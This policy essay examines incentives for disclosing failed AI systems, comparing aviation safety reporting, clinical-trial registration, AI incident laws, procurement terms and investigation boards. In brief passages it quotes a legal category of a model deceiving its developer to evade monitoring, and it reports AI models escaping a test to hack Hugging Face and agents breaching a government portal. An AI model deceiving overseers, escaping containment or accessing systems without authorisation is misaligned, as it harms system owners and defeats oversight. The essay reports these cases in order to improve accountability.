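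Even a well-informed agency may not act on what it knows. Kawakami and colleagues, cited by Chappidi and Singh, interviewed staff at US public agencies about how they decide whether to create or adopt AI tools, and found that pressure from outside organisations was a critical influence. An official who has read about another agency's failure may still have to explain to a minister or funder why their own agency is not using AI.

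### When a copied lesson misleads

There is a serious case against relying on other organisations' lessons at all. Agencies differ in their data, laws, staff and the people they serve, so a failure in one may be weak evidence about another. The OxRec formula, for example, was less accurate in a Dutch test than in the original Swedish study. An agency would therefore be unwise to accept or reject a system based on results from elsewhere, and could learn more by testing it on its own cases.

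A simple calculation shows when that argument holds. Suppose an agency thinks a system has a 50% chance of working, then learns that it failed at another agency. If the two agencies are alike in the ways that matter, the system will fail at both. If they are not, the other agency's result is irrelevant and the chance is still 50%. An agency that is 80% sure they are alike should reduce its estimate to 10%, but one that is 20% sure should reduce it to 40%.

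Suppose the agency runs its own trial, which gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the system works. A failed trial lowers the chance that the system works from 50% to 10%. The other agency's failure is therefore as informative as a failed local trial only if the agency is at least 80% sure that the two situations are alike. Few officials could justifiably be that confident after reading a short notice of withdrawal.

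But reading the other agency's report takes an hour, while a trial may take months. A report that explains the cause can also settle much of the doubt about whether the two agencies are similar enough for the lesson to apply. The invented benefits chatbot, for example, gave people an old appeal deadline because nobody had the job of updating its guidance. A second agency that knew only that the chatbot had given wrong advice might reject chatbots altogether. If it knew the cause, it could check whether any of its own staff had that job. If nobody did, it would know what to fix before it started. Otherwise, it would have little reason to be discouraged.

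Even in its strongest form, the counter-view therefore counts much more against copying other agencies' verdicts than against copying their tests. The first agency checked its chatbot with 400 questions from real claimants. The second could remove any personal details, change the questions that depend on local rules, and use them to test its own chatbot before launch. It would still have to write some new questions, because its claimants may ask about things that the first agency's claimants never did.

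## Incentives for disclosing failure

An agency can reuse another agency's test questions only if that agency releases them, and it usually gains nothing by doing so. Other fields with this problem have protected people who report mistakes, made reporting compulsory, required disclosure by contract, or given outside investigators the power to get the facts themselves. These methods have mostly dealt with failures that hurt someone or broke a rule, but many abandoned AI projects do neither.

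Suppose a council pays a company for software that summarises social workers' case notes. After eight months, staff check 200 summaries and find serious mistakes in 20. The council lets the contract lapse and tells nobody. Staff caught the mistakes before they affected any family, no journalist has heard of the tool, and the council has broken no law. Other councils are considering the same product.

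Leaving public spirit aside, the council will disclose the failure only if:

gain from disclosing + (chance that silence is discovered × penalty for silence) > cost of disclosing

Legal protection makes it less risky for an institution to disclose a failure, and a contract can reward disclosure. Compulsory reporting and investigations make silence riskier.

### Protection for people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn others. According to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, the investigation revealed this lack of information sharing, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, responded by creating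 a reporting programme.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and cabin crew send safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2011) describes NASA as a third party that receives and processes the reports. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. If the reporter broke a rule, the FAA waives the penalty, such as a suspended licence, in return for the report.

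NASA lists four conditions for the waiver. The reporter must have broken the rule by accident, and the event must not cast doubt on their competence or qualifications. The FAA must not have found them guilty of another violation in the previous five years. They must also file the report within ten days. Reports of accidents or crimes are not confidential, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

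The FAA can still find that a pilot who files a report broke the rule, but it waives the penalty, as Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains. When the FAA narrowed the original immunity in 1979, critics called the change a blow against safety, but pilots kept reporting, and NASA has now received more than two million reports. We can't easily tell how many accidents the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

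Pilots have a selfish reason to file a report, because doing so can get a suspension waived. The FAA never sees the report, but according to Air Facts Journal it usually has other information about the incident. If a pilot expects a 20% chance of a suspension that would cost $5,000 in lost pay, the waiver is worth $1,000 on average, and the form might take half an hour.

Without a gain of this sort, protection would not be enough. In the earlier example of five organisations, an organisation lost 2 points by publishing a failure. Even if legal protection removed all the embarrassment and the only loss was 0.1 points of staff time, each organisation would still do better by staying silent. The council is in this position because it broke no rule, so no regulator has a penalty to waive.

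Legal protection is more promising for AI failures that break the law. The FAA already forgoes fines against aviation businesses that detect their own violations, disclose them and promptly make sure they will not recur, according to AINonline's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). A related programme for employees brings in more than 100,000 reports a year. An employment regulator could offer similar terms to a company that discovers its hiring software discriminates against women. The company would have to correct the cause to qualify, so it would have an incentive to change its routines as well as disclose the failure.

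Frimpong wants legal protection for three steps of the proposed shutdown protocol: preserving the system's outputs, reviewing incidents, and naming the person responsible for the remaining risks. These steps produce the evidence that opponents would most like to use in court. Without protection, Frimpong argues, only the organisations with least to hide would adopt the protocol. That is probably right about voluntary adoption, but even with protection, organisations would have little reason to adopt the protocol unless they also gained something.

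The main objection to immunity is that it can deny victims redress. A claimant who missed an appeal because of a chatbot's out-of-date advice should not lose the right to sue just because the agency reported the mistake. Protecting the report but not the underlying facts would avoid this. The agency's analysis of what went wrong would be inadmissible, but the claimant could still obtain and use the conversation, the guidance in force that day and the warnings from phone advisers.

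US law already makes this distinction for transport accidents. Parties to a lawsuit for damages can use factual reports by National Transportation Safety Board investigators as evidence, but not the Board's own report, which contains its conclusions about the cause.

Protecting failure reports would still leave two loopholes. An organisation might try to put every awkward document into its protected report, so the protection should cover only what people write for the report, not existing records. Victims also cannot make claims over a failure they never hear about, so an organisation should have to tell them about it before it gets any protection.

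### Compulsory reporting

Clinical trials provide the best evidence on compulsory disclosure. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug and medical device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also post the results, usually within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

A sponsor that stops a clinical trial early marks it "suspended" if it may resume, "terminated" if it will not, or "withdrawn" if it never enrolled anyone. The sponsor must also give a brief reason. Registers of AI systems could copy these categories almost unchanged, because outsiders often cannot tell a paused system from an abandoned one.

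In 2015 Rebecca Williams and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health examined 905 terminated clinical trials that had posted results. Only 21% had ended because of what the data showed, such as harm from a drug. Another 68% had ended for other reasons, most often because too few patients joined, and 10% had no stated reason. Anyone who knew that a trial had stopped, but not why, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the drug.

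Compliance with the US law that requires sponsors to post clinical trial results has been poor. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of Oxford University checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of them, including 41% on time. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the researchers knew of no sponsor that had paid one.

Still, the researchers could calculate those figures because sponsors register trials before anyone knows the results, so they could tell which results were missing. Nobody can do the same for abandoned AI systems, because no comparable list includes most of them from the start.

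The main AI laws on incident reporting are triggered by serious incidents, not by the abandonment of a system. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, policing and deciding on benefits, to report "serious incidents": deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

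California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require incident reports from developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three. California and New York count a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

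- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

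New York's RAISE Act has very similar definitions, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

| Law | Deadline for reporting | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Originally August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring |
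| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

The Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Withdrawing a system does not trigger any of these duties to report an incident. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model, but not when it retires one. The EU AI Act comes closer, because a supplier that finds its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and inform its customers. The Act also provides for a database that shows whether each registered system is still on the market, though suppliers need not say why they took one off. The American laws would not cover the council's summariser because they apply only to developers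 of frontier models, and the case would not count as a serious incident in the EU because nobody was harmed.

Even dramatic failures can fall outside a law's definitions. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

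On 18 November, California published recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the state adopts both, a forced shutdown would presumably leave an official record, but an ordinary withdrawal still would not.

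Confidentiality also limits what others can learn. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California must instead publish an annual summary without names, the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It is much easier to keep hundreds of thousands of pilots anonymous than a few AI companies. In January 2026 only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, were publicly known to meet SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). With two companies, each would recognize the other's incidents, so officials might remove most of the useful detail.

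*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators compare cases but not help other developers avoid the same mistakes.

SB 53's supporters could reply that the law is meant to inform lawmakers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and calls for California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Confidential reports are a reasonable start by that standard, but they are a poor way to teach other organisations.

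The strongest objection to mandatory disclosure is that people can comply without revealing anything. A council that had to explain why it dropped the summariser could truthfully write "contract expired". Random checks would deter this only if they were fairly common or the penalties were heavy. Suppose a vague answer saves an agency 2 points of embarrassment, and auditors check ten of the 314 uses that US agencies listed as retired in 2025. Each entry has about a 3% chance of being checked, so the penalty would have to exceed 60 points. If auditors checked a fifth of the entries, just over 10 points would be enough.

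New York can at least punish developers for not disclosing failures. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that the state attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law. But a 10% chance of a $1 million fine costs $100,000 on average, or 0.02% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large" under the law. Bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

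### Conditions of purchase

To encourage disclosure, a buyer can hold back part of the price until the supplier delivers a closure report and the system's data. Unlike a fine, this works without anyone discovering that the supplier failed to disclose.

Research funding offers the closest evidence. The UK's Health Technology Assessment programme, which pays for trials of medical treatments, requires a full report from each project, publishes it in the programme's own journal, and withholds part of the funding until the report arrives. A 2013 study found that more than 90% of its projects had published a report or were going to, well above the 64% of American trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The comparison isn't exact, since many of the American trials were funded by companies, and the British programme also had editors who chased late authors.

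The same method could work for AI. If the council's contract was worth £200,000 and it held back 5%, the supplier would have £10,000 at stake. Preparing the report and exporting the data might cost £4,000, so the supplier would be £6,000 better off by doing it. The contract could require these things when the system ends, whoever ends it:

- Within 30 days, the supplier hands over every summary, with its date and the version of the software that produced it, in a format the council can read.
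- The supplier keeps a working copy available for 90 days so that the council can repeat its tests.
- The supplier lists the faults it knew about and what it did about them.
- The council may publish its test results and share them with other public bodies.

Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without permission. Programmers call these terms "DeWitt clauses", after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. A council that signed such a licence might be unable to warn neighbouring councils about poor test results, even if it wanted to.

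Frimpong argues that large buyers such as banks, health systems and government agencies could spread closure reports by refusing to do business without them, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to document their own failures. This argument is convincing for suppliers that would be hurt by losing the contract, but one council has little power over a large technology company that sells on standard terms. A clause in a national purchasing agreement would put more pressure on suppliers, because a supplier that refused it would lose access to many public customers at once.

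The bigger weakness is that the contract binds the supplier but not the buyer. The council holds the most important fact, that 20 of the 200 summaries were bad, and can choose not to publish it. A government department that gives the council money for AI could impose the same condition by withholding the last part of the grant until the council publishes its results. This approach would not cover a system that an organisation built with its own money and staff, as Amazon did with its hiring tool.

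Suppliers may also write reports that blame their customers, which is a reason to insist on the data. If a supplier claims that social workers' notes were too untidy, another council can run tidy notes through the same software and see whether the mistakes disappear.

### Independent investigators

Transport accident boards investigate without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, looks for causes instead of assigning legal blame, and publishes its findings. It cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations, but the transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. Most public inquiries close once they have reported, so no one is left to insist on a reply.

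The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the fatal crash that preceded Uber's withdrawal of its self-driving cars from Arizona. It reported in 2019 that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Other developers could check their own software for the same omission, which they could not have done from Uber's announcement that it was leaving Arizona.

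In 2022 President Biden created a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) describes the board's reviews of a widespread software flaw called Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and an intrusion into US government email accounts that Microsoft hosted. The board's 2024 report on the intrusion concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", a finding that Microsoft would have been very unlikely to publish about itself.

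On 21 January 2025 President Trump disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign. The board had no replacement as of 20 November 2026. Rosenzweig wrote in the same week as outages at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Some people suspected a connection with AI, but no independent body was available to investigate. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem and the transport secretary blamed a router, and both explanations may be correct.

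In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed a bill to create a possible successor, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). It would have five members, technical staff and, unlike the old board, the power to subpoena witnesses. It would examine attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure, along with near misses, and would not assign legal fault. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

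Markey argues that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures. The same week, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the agency that ran robodebt. The breach happened in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said the company first notified the government on 10 September, by emailing a general inbox. An investigator with a subpoena could establish who at OpenAI knew what in August.

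Investigation boards can be a politically vulnerable way to learn from abandoned AI systems. Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order, so his successor could remove it at once, whereas Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board an independent agency by law in the 1970s. Markey's proposal for a statutory board would correct this, though the president would still appoint its members.

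The other drawback is that boards can investigate only a few cases. Each full investigation takes months of expert work, so boards rightly concentrate on large or alarming incidents and would never investigate the council's summariser. The threat of an investigation gives organisations a reason to be honest about disasters, but does little to change their incentives to disclose failures that attract little attention.

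### How much each would reveal about a quiet failure

The table applies each approach to the council's tool, which it dropped for poor performance without hurting anyone.

| Approach | What other councils would learn under current arrangements | What they could learn if governments adapted it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Nothing, because there is no penalty to waive | Whatever a generous council chose to volunteer |
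| Compulsory reporting | Nothing, because the incident laws depend on harm or grave risk | That the tool had ended and a short reason, plus the error rate if the form asked for it |
| Conditions of purchase | Nothing, unless the contract already had such terms | The error rate, the faulty summaries with personal details removed, and the supplier's list of known faults |
| Independent investigators | Nothing | Probably nothing, unless investigators chose some withdrawals at random |

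Purchase conditions would reveal the most about a particular tool, while compulsory reporting would cover the most tools, including those organisations built themselves. Each would also make up for weaknesses in the other. A one-line reason in a register is easy to fudge, but harder if the supplier has already handed over the data behind it. Register entries would help councils find closure reports by telling them whom to ask.

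The council would have to register the tool when it signed the contract, as sponsors do with trials. If the duty began only when the tool was abandoned, the council could say nothing and nobody would notice. With an entry from the start, an abandoned tool would stay marked "in use" until someone changed it, and a neighbouring council that phoned to ask how it was going would soon find out that it had been dropped.

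That call would be worth making. With 20 bad summaries in a sample of 200, the true error rate was probably between 6% and 15%. A council might accept that rate if it planned to have staff check every summary, but would not if it planned to file them unread.

Legal protection would matter more if one of the 20 summaries had left out a warning about a child and a social worker had relied on that summary. The council would have to explain the failure while expecting a lawsuit, and its lawyers would want the register entry to be as short as possible. They would have less reason to cut the council's written analysis if the law protected it, while the family kept its right to the case notes, the summary and compensation.
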